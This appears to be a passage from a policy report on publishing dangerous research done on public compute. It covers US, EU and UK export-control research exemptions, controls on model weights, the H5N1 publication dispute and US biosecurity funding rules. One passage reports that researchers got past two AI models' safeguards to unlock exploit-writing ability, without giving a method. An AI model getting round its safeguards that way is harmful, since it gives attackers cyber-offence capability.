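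Of the four arguments, this one allows the least secrecy about models. A model released two years late is not an alternative to current commercial models, and controlled access would leave most users without one. The argument applies much less to other outputs, since a list of successful attacks on a model does little to help anyone build a competitor.

In their white paper, Sieker and colleagues accept a range from full openness to restricted access for data, but ask for universal access to model weights. They also advise governments to treat AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Universal release of weights is easy to defend on that assumption, but much harder to defend for a model with a hazardous capability.

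### Rivals and hostile states

Research published for taxpayers is also available to foreign governments. For most knowledge this does taxpayers no harm, since a paper on sea ice is just as useful to everyone else after a rival reads it. But some knowledge is valuable because rivals lack it, and publishing it destroys that value.

Model weights are the clearest case, because a laboratory that downloads them gets the product of the computing without needing the chips that trained the model. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nagar and Eaves see signs of resulting shortages there. Chinese researchers are also used to working with downloaded models. Of the Chinese papers in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample that actively used a model in 2023–2025, only 3 per cent used one available solely through a company's interface, the lowest share of any group.

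For now, the best answer to the concern that publication helps rivals is that public projects have released little that a rival lacks. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC machines to develop open language models. Tan and colleagues, one of whom has funding from the project, call the quality of such European models "still unremarkable" compared with model families such as the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. A rival who can download Qwen gains little from a weaker European model.

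This answer depends on the size of the machines. Ten million GPU hours equal about 1,140 GPUs running for a year. According to Interface, the European Commission was considering gigafactories with 75,000 GPUs or more, and one of those could supply that many hours in less than a week. If public machines start to produce models near the frontier, requiring users to release the weights will give rivals something they do not already have.

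### Companies and researchers who stay away

A publication condition can also drive away the people a programme hopes to attract. In 2025, Nagar and Eaves reported that companies could take part in EuroHPC if they committed to publishing their results. In Interface's Polish interviews, six of the ten respondents raised concerns about the security of their intellectual property. One start-up attributed up to 95 per cent of its value to data it had collected and labelled. It had bought its own machines, mainly to save money but also to protect that data. The respondents were discussing ownership and leaks rather than a duty to publish, so the interviews are only indirect evidence that publication conditions deter firms.

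Funders' own behaviour is better evidence that firms were unhappy with the terms for open science. EuroHPC now runs a separate Industrial Innovation track, which is free for start-ups and small firms. Bayern Innovativ, an innovation agency in Bavaria, says the track offers allocations of more than 50,000 GPU hours for up to a year. EuroHPC would have had less reason to create it if the open science terms had suited firms.

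Defenders of strict conditions may answer that firms can buy computing time elsewhere, and that free computing time should go to people who share their findings. This argument is convincing if a programme exists only to support science, but much less so if the government also wants it to create companies. Nagar and Eaves leave open whether public computing should serve only producers of public goods.

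Academics with sensitive projects have fewer alternatives. Those who leave public computers will often depend on AI companies, including ones whose models they want to test. Tan and colleagues write that companies may give outside evaluators credits worth $1,000 or more, but can monitor the work and withdraw access. Evaluators often cannot tell whether they are testing the version the public uses. A publication rule meant to reduce dependence on these companies could therefore push safety researchers towards them.

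Other researchers may choose a safer subject. This effect is hard to measure because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record, so a study of published papers cannot detect it. It could still matter. Davies and Vipra list AI safety among the subjects that may be neglected without public computing because they do not fit commercial priorities.

Admission rules should deter few researchers on sensitive projects, since most of these projects produce mainly publishable results. American universities also have a legal reason to keep their research publishable, because export law exempts publishable research from many controls. A duty to publish every result is more likely to deter researchers, because they must accept it before they know what they will find.

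## Export controls and the exemption for published research

Research that scientists intend and are free to publish falls outside most US export controls, so a team can share it with foreign colleagues without a licence. Research that the team has agreed to keep private may be subject to them. A team that withholds a dangerous result can therefore bring it under controls that would never have applied if the team had posted it online.

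### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military data.

The statute behind the EAR defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, a piece of software or another technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A precision lathe, the program that drives it and the unpublished drawings for building it are therefore separate items, and each may need its own export licence.

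BIS lists the items it controls most closely and the countries for which each needs a licence. Items not on the list can still be subject to the EAR, but they usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or are meant for a forbidden use such as a weapons programme. So a result that loses the research exemption becomes subject to the EAR, but sharing it may not require a licence.

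Sharing information inside the United States can also count as an export. Under the rule on *deemed exports*, a person who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to the foreign national's country. The rule does not treat U.S. permanent residents as foreign nationals. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, quotes the rule of the time, under which a release could happen through a conversation or a foreign national's inspection of American equipment. BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, and an inspection now counts only if it reveals controlled technology. Conversation still counts, so a professor who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign student may have exported it.

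Foreign students do much of the research in American computing departments. Without an exemption, a university would have to check the citizenship of everyone in a discussion against the legal classification of its subject.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

The exemption grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. The Defense Department and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Corson report of 1982 concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

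The administration pursued the matter further in December 1982, when it ordered a review, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (White House, 1982), to develop a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Such a policy would have created a category between open and secret research.

Almost three years later, President Reagan took the opposite approach when he signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the government was to classify the research. Each agency had to decide whether to classify the research before awarding a grant, and to review its grants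 periodically afterwards.

Directive 189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development and production. It does not depend on how much harm a result could do.

Universities welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The directive's last sentence leaves one gap, because it forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control laws are statutes. Directive 189 alone therefore could not protect a university from them, which is why the exemption in the export regulations matters.

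The directive has nevertheless lasted. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008, and the Federation of American Scientists later reported a nearly identical memorandum from Under Secretary Ashton Carter.

### Freedom to publish

Under section 734.8 of the EAR, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology or software from fundamental research is not subject to the regulations if it is "intended to be published". The section defines researchers as intending to publish to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction. Research counts as fundamental only if the team has accepted no restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons.

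Research intended for publication qualifies for the exemption even if no scientific journal ever accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

A companion rule, section 734.7, covers information that is already public, for example in libraries, at open conferences or on websites that anyone can read. It also lets authors who intend to make a manuscript public send it without a licence to foreign co-authors and reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research and to the organisers of open conferences (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018).

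Some kinds of review before publication do not affect the exemption. A sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, and a university may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. Federal agencies and federally funded laboratories may review papers by their own scientists. But if a team gives a sponsor the right to block a paper because its findings are alarming, the team's results stop counting as intended for publication until the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it.

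A researcher, institution or company can also end the exemption for a result by deciding to keep it restricted or proprietary. Under a note to section 734.8, the result then becomes subject to the EAR if it is the kind of thing the EAR covers. The note applies equally to a company protecting a trade secret and a safety team withholding a method of attack.

The ITAR have a similar rule for research at accredited universities in the United States. According to the text reproduced by Stony Brook University, university research no longer counts as fundamental if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government pays for the research and attaches specific controls on who may see them.

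These rules explain several of the access terms for public compute. An operator that admits only publishable projects can reasonably treat their results as exempt, regardless of the users' citizenship. NERSC's agreement for free use gives neither side a veto over the other's papers, so users remain free to publish. Berkeley Lab, which runs NERSC, warns its staff that a project loses the exemption if a sponsor or the government must approve its publications, or if the project accepts limits on the citizenship of its team. A general clause telling users to obey export law, like the one at Idaho National Laboratory, does not remove the exemption, because the EAR expressly exclude such reminders from the restrictions that would.

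However, export law does not explain why an operator would require users to publish. The exemption depends on researchers being free to publish and intending to do so, and an admission rule is enough to establish both. A duty to publish is useful evidence of intention, but an operator could drop it without putting its users' exemption at risk.

The wording of any exception for dangerous results would matter more. If the funder could forbid publication, the whole project might lose the exemption from the start. If the team made that decision, it would remain free to publish, and only a result it chose to withhold would become subject to the EAR. A team could also voluntarily submit a paper for government review. Under another note to section 734.8, the research then counts as intended for publication when the team releases it in line with the review. The note does not settle the result's status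 before then.

### A foreign doctoral student on a public cluster

Suppose a Chinese citizen is a doctoral student at an American university, in a research group with a NAIRR allocation on a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips. The group is training a model to find faults in the software that runs water plants. The student gains access to four things during the project, and the law treats each one separately.

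Exporting these chips to China requires a licence, but a student from China who uses them in Texas has not exported them, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code, not equipment. The student may also read the user manual, because the control list's entry on computer technology excludes information about using AI computers of this class (BIS 2025). That exclusion would not cover confidential design documents for the chips. If the student went home for the summer and logged in from Beijing, the university could cite three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, under these opinions remote use of cloud software is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred.

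A company that makes control equipment lends the group its unpublished source code. The exemption does not cover this code because it did not arise from the research. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* states that the protection does not automatically extend to software or proprietary information that researchers receive. The university must find out the code's export classification before the student sees it, and it may need a licence. On Berkeley Lab's reading, the project's own results could also lose the exemption if the company insisted on a team of US citizens and the university agreed. These limits on the exemption explain why NAIRR asks applicants to declare export-controlled code and why NERSC bans it without prior approval.

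What the student learns from textbooks and ordinary courses is exempt. The know-how that the group develops is also exempt, even if nobody writes it down, because it arises during fundamental research. But if the company's engineer explains an unpublished design to the student over the telephone, the engineer has released the company's technology.

The paper, code and model weights are exempt as long as the group intends to publish them and is free to do so. The student may take them home. Under older official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a graduate could send doctoral research abroad without a licence if it qualified as fundamental research. Otherwise, the graduate needed a licence or a specific exception.

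Suppose the model turns out to be able to break into working water plants, and the group decides never to publish the method. The method becomes subject to the EAR from that point, and the group has to consult the control list. One entry covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which is software that defeats a computer's defences. If the method falls under that entry, the group may need a licence to keep discussing it with the student who helped discover it, although it would not have needed one to put the method on a public website.

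The entry exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", so the group can tell the manufacturer how the attack works so that the flaw can be repaired. If the method fits no entry on the list, becoming subject to the EAR would change little for this student, but the group would still have to keep the method from embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations.

Most security researchers would delay publication rather than keep the fault secret permanently, giving the manufacturer perhaps six months to repair it. They would have a good argument that the exemption continues during the delay, because they still intend to publish and nobody has forbidden it. But section 734.8 expressly allows a delay only for patents, so a cautious university would ask BIS before relying on that argument.

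### What the exemption leaves out

A few kinds of material stay under export control even after publication. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets conditions that include making the source code publicly available. This rule is a legacy of the government's long disputes with cryptographers. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), files posted on the internet also stay under control if they are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame.

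These two exceptions show that published material can still be subject to export controls. Both concern files that a machine can run, and model weights are also files of that kind. BIS could presumably write a similar exception for weights, though it would face a free-speech lawsuit.

The exemption also does not affect classified information, trade sanctions, or promises a researcher has made to a sponsor. It does not depend on how dangerous the research is, so it applies equally to a method for making a pathogen more contagious and a better forecast of sea ice, if both come out of open research.

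### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world, and BIS said it would presume that every application should be denied. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for a model's ability.

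Organisations headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could use an exception if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A model trained on Isambard-AI or JUPITER, which both use Nvidia chips, could therefore have come under US law even if it never entered the United States.

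Published weights were exempt. Models derived from them were also exempt unless the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. BIS also exempted unpublished models no more capable than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control. The security guidelines for foreign data centres ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Under this exemption, the guidelines were not to prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights, data or code.

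A university with a model above the threshold would have faced a more extreme version of the student's problem. It could have posted the weights for anyone to download, but emailing them to one trusted colleague in India would have required a licence that BIS was inclined to refuse.

BIS argued for the control partly because a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent use of everything the model could do. Publishing the weights would give it the same access. BIS defended the exemption with a judgement that could become outdated, because it was based on the models of the time. It knew of no open model trained above the threshold, considered open models weaker than closed ones, and concluded that "for now" the benefits of openness outweighed the risks. Those benefits included letting small independent groups study how to make models safe.

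Users of public compute were far from the threshold anyway. An Isambard-AI chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ training operations a second, so the largest British allocation, 1.4 million GPU hours, would supply about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold. All 5,448 of the machine's chips would need about seven months to reach the threshold at peak speed, which real training runs do not sustain. JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips, would need about seven weeks at the same speed per chip, so the largest public machines could reach the threshold if a government gave one project most of a machine's capacity.

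On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew the final rule on 13 March, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, treated the decision not to enforce as itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress, which BIS had not done. In mid-2026 the control was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS planned to repeal it formally by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

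### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

The Commerce Department had a faster way to restrict exports than the weights rule, which remained unused. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the wording in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to export them to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. The company could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

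According to press reports, another US company had told officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and so gained access to their full ability to find unknown software faults and write working attacks. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said that other companies' models shared them.

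Officials call this kind of message an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one to cover every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the action had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

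Mayer Brown found that the letter was new in two other ways. BIS had previously tried to control a model's weights, but here it appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model through the company's interface as a release, despite the three advisory opinions that the industry had relied on for years. The January 2025 rule had expressly put no new restrictions on such remote use. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the government's powers.

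On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and at the end of the month he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the withdrawal, which was based on a new assessment of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Lutnick did not reject the legal theory in the withdrawal, and the lawsuit may end without a ruling because the controls no longer exist.

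A university that publishes its models has much better protection than Anthropic had. BIS's power to send such letters on military-intelligence grounds covers items subject to the EAR. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, and neither are unpublished weights from fundamental research that a team is free to publish and intends to publish. But once a university decides to keep a dangerous model private, it is in much the same legal position as a company.

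Export controls pose a harder problem for *managed access*, in which a developer lets vetted users work with a sensitive model but withholds it from the public. If remote use is an export, a university that offers a withheld model to approved researchers abroad may need a licence for each country, and for each foreign national on campus. A cluster's operator knows who its users are and could exclude foreigners more easily than Anthropic could. But Berkeley Lab warns that a project that accepts citizenship restrictions can forfeit its exemption. The June letter therefore weakened managed access, one of the more promising ways to share a dangerous result with a few people.

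The risk to universities is small at present. The letter concerned two of the most capable commercial models, and a model that a university trains from scratch will be far weaker. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with what these models could do in an attack and did not claim authority over AI models in general. That reading would reassure most academic teams, but it would be less reassuring to a team that trains a specialised model to break into software.

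### The British and European exemptions

Britain and the European Union control much the same technologies as the United States, because their lists draw on the same international agreements. All three lists include intrusion-software technology, for example. But the research exemptions in Britain and the EU work differently from those in the United States, and a promise to publish does much less to exempt research there.

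The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 exempts technology in the public domain, meaning technology already available without restrictions on passing it on. It also exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena and not aimed chiefly at a practical objective. British law has both exemptions in nearly the same words because Britain kept the EU's earlier rules when it left the EU.

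The American exemption is broader than the European one because it includes applied research. It also begins earlier, covering a result while the manuscript is still a draft if the team intends to publish it. In Europe an unpublished manuscript is not yet in the public domain, so its authors may need a licence to publish it if it contains controlled technology and the research is not basic.

European researchers, however, lose less by keeping a result private, because whether their research is basic depends on its purpose. A finding about fundamental principles remains basic even if its author never publishes it. A funder in Britain could therefore reserve the right to stop a publication without affecting the exemption.

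Neither system has a general rule on deemed exports. A foreign student in Bristol can usually work with controlled technology without an export licence, though Britain vets some foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects before they start. Sending the technology abroad, or taking it there on a laptop, is an export. Both systems also have catch-all controls, which can require a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows they are meant for weapons of mass destruction.

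The conflict between publishing and export control is more direct for users of Isambard-AI than it is in the United States. Bristol's terms require users to disseminate their useful results and make them wholly responsible for obeying export law. Unlike an American duty to publish, which helps to take a result out of the EAR, this duty does not change the result's legal status. A user whose applied research produced controlled technology would have to obtain a licence before publishing it. Such cases should be rare, because the control lists mostly cover hardware, materials and the knowledge needed to make them, and few AI papers contain that knowledge.

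### The Dutch licence for an influenza paper

The best-known test of the European rules involved an H5N1 bird flu virus that Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made. The virus could spread through the air between ferrets, and the group wanted to publish the work in *Science*. While biosecurity experts argued over whether it should be published, the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to the American journal was an export that needed a licence under EU law. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reported that Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, suggested in March 2012 that the government could block publication by refusing the licence.

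Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. The paper was published, and Erasmus went to court to establish that no licence had been needed.

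Fouchier argued that the study was basic research because it aimed to understand how H5N1 comes to spread among mammals, and that his methods were already well known. In September 2013 the district court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court reasoned that the work went beyond basic research because making the virus airborne was "a practical goal". It also reasoned that courts should interpret exemptions strictly so that the controls remain effective, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

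In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment because Erasmus had already received its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal court did not settle any scientific question. The lower court should not have ruled, and its reasoning has no force as precedent. The Dutch government still considered its approach vindicated, according to Arms Control Law. According to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, available from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the ministries decided during the dispute to develop a common biosecurity policy, and the science ministry asked the Dutch academy of sciences who should assess dual-use research.

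If another European court adopted the district court's test, much AI research would fail it. A team that trains a model to find software faults has a practical goal, and so does a team that measures how much a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. Neither could confidently call its work basic research or rely on a promise to its funder to publish. Both would have to check their results against the control list before submitting a paper, and if they found a match, they would need an export licence like the one Fouchier obtained.

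## How biosecurity policy handles the publication of dangerous findings

American officials had already tried to prevent two papers from being published in full, including the one for which Fouchier needed a Dutch licence. The other came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin, which had made a similar virus. Both groups used ferrets because they catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. In 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government referred both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises it on dual-use research in the life sciences.

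### The request to withhold details

The board recommended that the journals print the general findings without the details that would let a reader repeat the work. It made the recommendation on 30 November 2011, and NIH released it on 20 December, according to an unsigned online timeline, *H5N1*. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the board feared someone could use a full account of the methods to endanger public health. In a January 2012 statement in *Science*, the board's members said they had been unanimous and called the potential harm unusually large.

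The board could only advise. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, NIH agreed with the board's recommendation and both journals held the papers back, though no rule required them to. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it. Government officials said they were working on a plan.

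On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss them. They later extended the pause to about a year. It reduced the chance of a laboratory accident but did not affect the two manuscripts, because the results already existed.

### Why redaction failed

The plan Alberts asked for never materialised. Someone would have had to decide which scientists needed the details, vet them, send them the material and make sure they kept it secret. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people had the strongest claim, since they could look for the same genetic changes in local samples. Many of those countries had no arrangement with the United States for handling sensitive research. They also supplied virus samples to the rest of the world, under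 a 2011 international agreement that linked sharing samples to sharing the benefits.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought influenza researchers and health officials together in Geneva. They concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted sharing quickly enough, because national laws differed. They preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

American law also made it harder to withhold details. If the Wisconsin group had agreed to do so, those details would have lost the research exemption from export controls, and sending them to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. The public might also have been able to obtain copies held by NIH through the Freedom of Information Act.

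The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. According to NIH, the members had considered clearer accounts of the experiments, advice from influenza specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and security information. They concluded that the findings would help with influenza surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. Fouchier's revision also made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to many news reports.

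NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the new advice in a statement dated 20 April, according to the National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directed CIDRAP, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March agenda to produce the reversal. Whether or not he was right, the reversal is weak evidence that the board had been wrong in December, because the members were by then judging different manuscripts with more information. There was also no workable way to give the details to a limited audience, so a member who still thought that was the best choice could not have put it into practice.

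### Conditions on funding

While the board was meeting in March, the government issued the first of several policies that moved most of the control from finished manuscripts to grants. The table shows who reviews research under each policy, when they review it, and what power they have.

| Rule | Who reviews | When | Power over the work | Power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | The agencies that fund the research | At the proposal stage and during the project | Can require changes, refuse funding or end it | Can request redaction or classify the research |
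| 2014 policy | The researcher and a committee at the institution, then the funding agency | When the work involves a listed agent and type of experiment | Agency approves a plan to reduce risk and can withdraw funds | Plan can cover how the team reports results |
| 2017 framework | An expert panel in the funding department | Before the award | Panel advises, agency decides | Approval depends partly on responsible communication |
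| 2024 policy | Researcher, institution and agency, plus a departmental panel for the riskiest projects | Before the work starts | Agency can refuse funding or attach conditions | Through the risk plan |
| 2025 executive order | Funding agencies | At once, for projects under way | Ends or suspends funding | None |
| 2026 policy | Researcher and institution, then one body for the whole government | Before the award, with a duty to stop later if danger emerges | Bans funding for the most dangerous work, and the body advises on borderline projects | Through the risk plan, with extra checks suggested to journals |

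The 2012 policy introduced the category of *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life sciences research that scientists can reasonably expect to yield something that could be used directly to cause serious harm. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. If changes to a project could not reduce the risk enough, the funding agency could ask the authors to redact their paper, classify the research under Directive 189, or end the project's funding. The policy allowed voluntary redaction even though that approach had run into problems three months earlier, and there was still no system for distributing the withheld details.

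The 2014 policy required universities to set up committees to review such work. Later that year the government also stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. That pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals on enhanced pandemic pathogens. One of its eight criteria was that the team could be expected to communicate its results responsibly, so a panel could consider publication before the research began.

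The U.S. government's 2024 policy merged these three sets of rules. It was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. The day before it was to start, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen properties that make it more harmful. NIH's notice, as the University of Maine quotes it, ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended support for the rest. In September 2025, the American magazine *Reason* reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

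The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding work on a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and aims to produce, produces, or runs a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one. The policy applies to any agent, whereas most earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens.

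Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution weighs the risks and benefits with them. The proposal then goes to a single review body, which has about 90 days to advise the funding agency on whether the ban covers the work. The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer. Its members will include government officials, so it is independent of the funding agency but not of the government. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said did not fall under the ban.

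The new system was slow to start. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

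The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee approved, would give the reviewers more power. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board whose decisions on federal funding would bind the agencies.

### Reviewing research before it starts

The influenza dispute is the best argument for reviewing research before it begins. By the time the board advised redaction, Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in Malta, and *New Scientist* and *ScienceInsider* had reported on it. Two laboratories knew how to do the work, and journal referees had read the manuscripts. Redaction might have slowed an outsider, but the result was already known. Review at the publication stage also came too late to reduce the risk of a laboratory accident during the experiments.

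A funder also has more power before the work starts, when it can simply decline to pay for a proposal. Once a private university's researchers have written an unclassified paper, American officials can ask them not to publish it, but an order would face a free-speech challenge. Researchers also have less to lose at the start, when a rejection means losing some weeks of writing. If a finished paper is suppressed, they may lose years of work, so they have a strong reason to argue that it is safe.

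Because reviewers must act on predictions, they can stop work that would have harmed nobody. About 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, told the reporters that the policy might be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that broad bans will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

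Early review can also miss a danger completely. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive to control mouse plagues reported making a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. A reviewer reading a pest-control proposal would have had little reason to expect this. The 2026 policy would have the same difficulty because it excludes dangerous outcomes that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", and most surprises fall into that group.

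The policy requires researchers to keep checking their work for unexpected dangers. If research may have crossed into the banned category, they must stop immediately and tell the funder and their institution within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise or report an unexpected danger can lose federal money and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Researchers therefore have good reason to report doubtful cases, but also a reason to avoid the field, since an honest mistake could end a career.

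The duty to report is much better than none, but it covers the experiment more fully than the finding. The policy does not specify who decides whether a team that has stopped its experiment may publish what it has learned. A project's risk plan can include "information sharing management" and advance notice to a journal, and authors must describe such measures if the journal asks about them. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and editors may examine a worrying manuscript more strictly than usual. According to the health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

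If an American team unexpectedly got a dangerous result today, the government would probably hear about it sooner than it heard about the influenza viruses, but it would still have no standing system for sharing the details with the people who need them. If a risk plan limited what the team could publish, the project might also lose its research exemption from the export regulations. The policy expressly leaves those regulations in force and does not address this side effect.

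### Research done only on a computer

Most users of public compute never handle a pathogen, and the American rules place few restrictions on them. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. Under the 2026 policy, "purely computational" research is not prohibited, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

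A team could use a NAIRR allocation to train a model that proposes changes to a virus, then publish the model and a list of its designs. The policy does not prohibit this. A second team that applies for a federal grant to make one of those viruses in a laboratory has to go through the review. The published designs could also help a third group, abroad or privately funded, that does not go through the review because it does not apply for federal money.

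There are reasons to limit the review of computational research. A digital design cannot by itself infect anyone, and many AI-generated designs may not work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Reviewing every computational project would also cover a great deal of ordinary biology. But this reasoning is about physical safety, and the policy's own definition of serious harm to society includes harm caused by information. The policy does little about that hazard when a computer produces the information.

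Computational biologists cannot ignore the policy, even when it does not prohibit their work. Its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics (the computational study of biological data), and institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences projects against the policy's definitions. In most cases, a computational biologist can state that the work involves no biological agent and continue.

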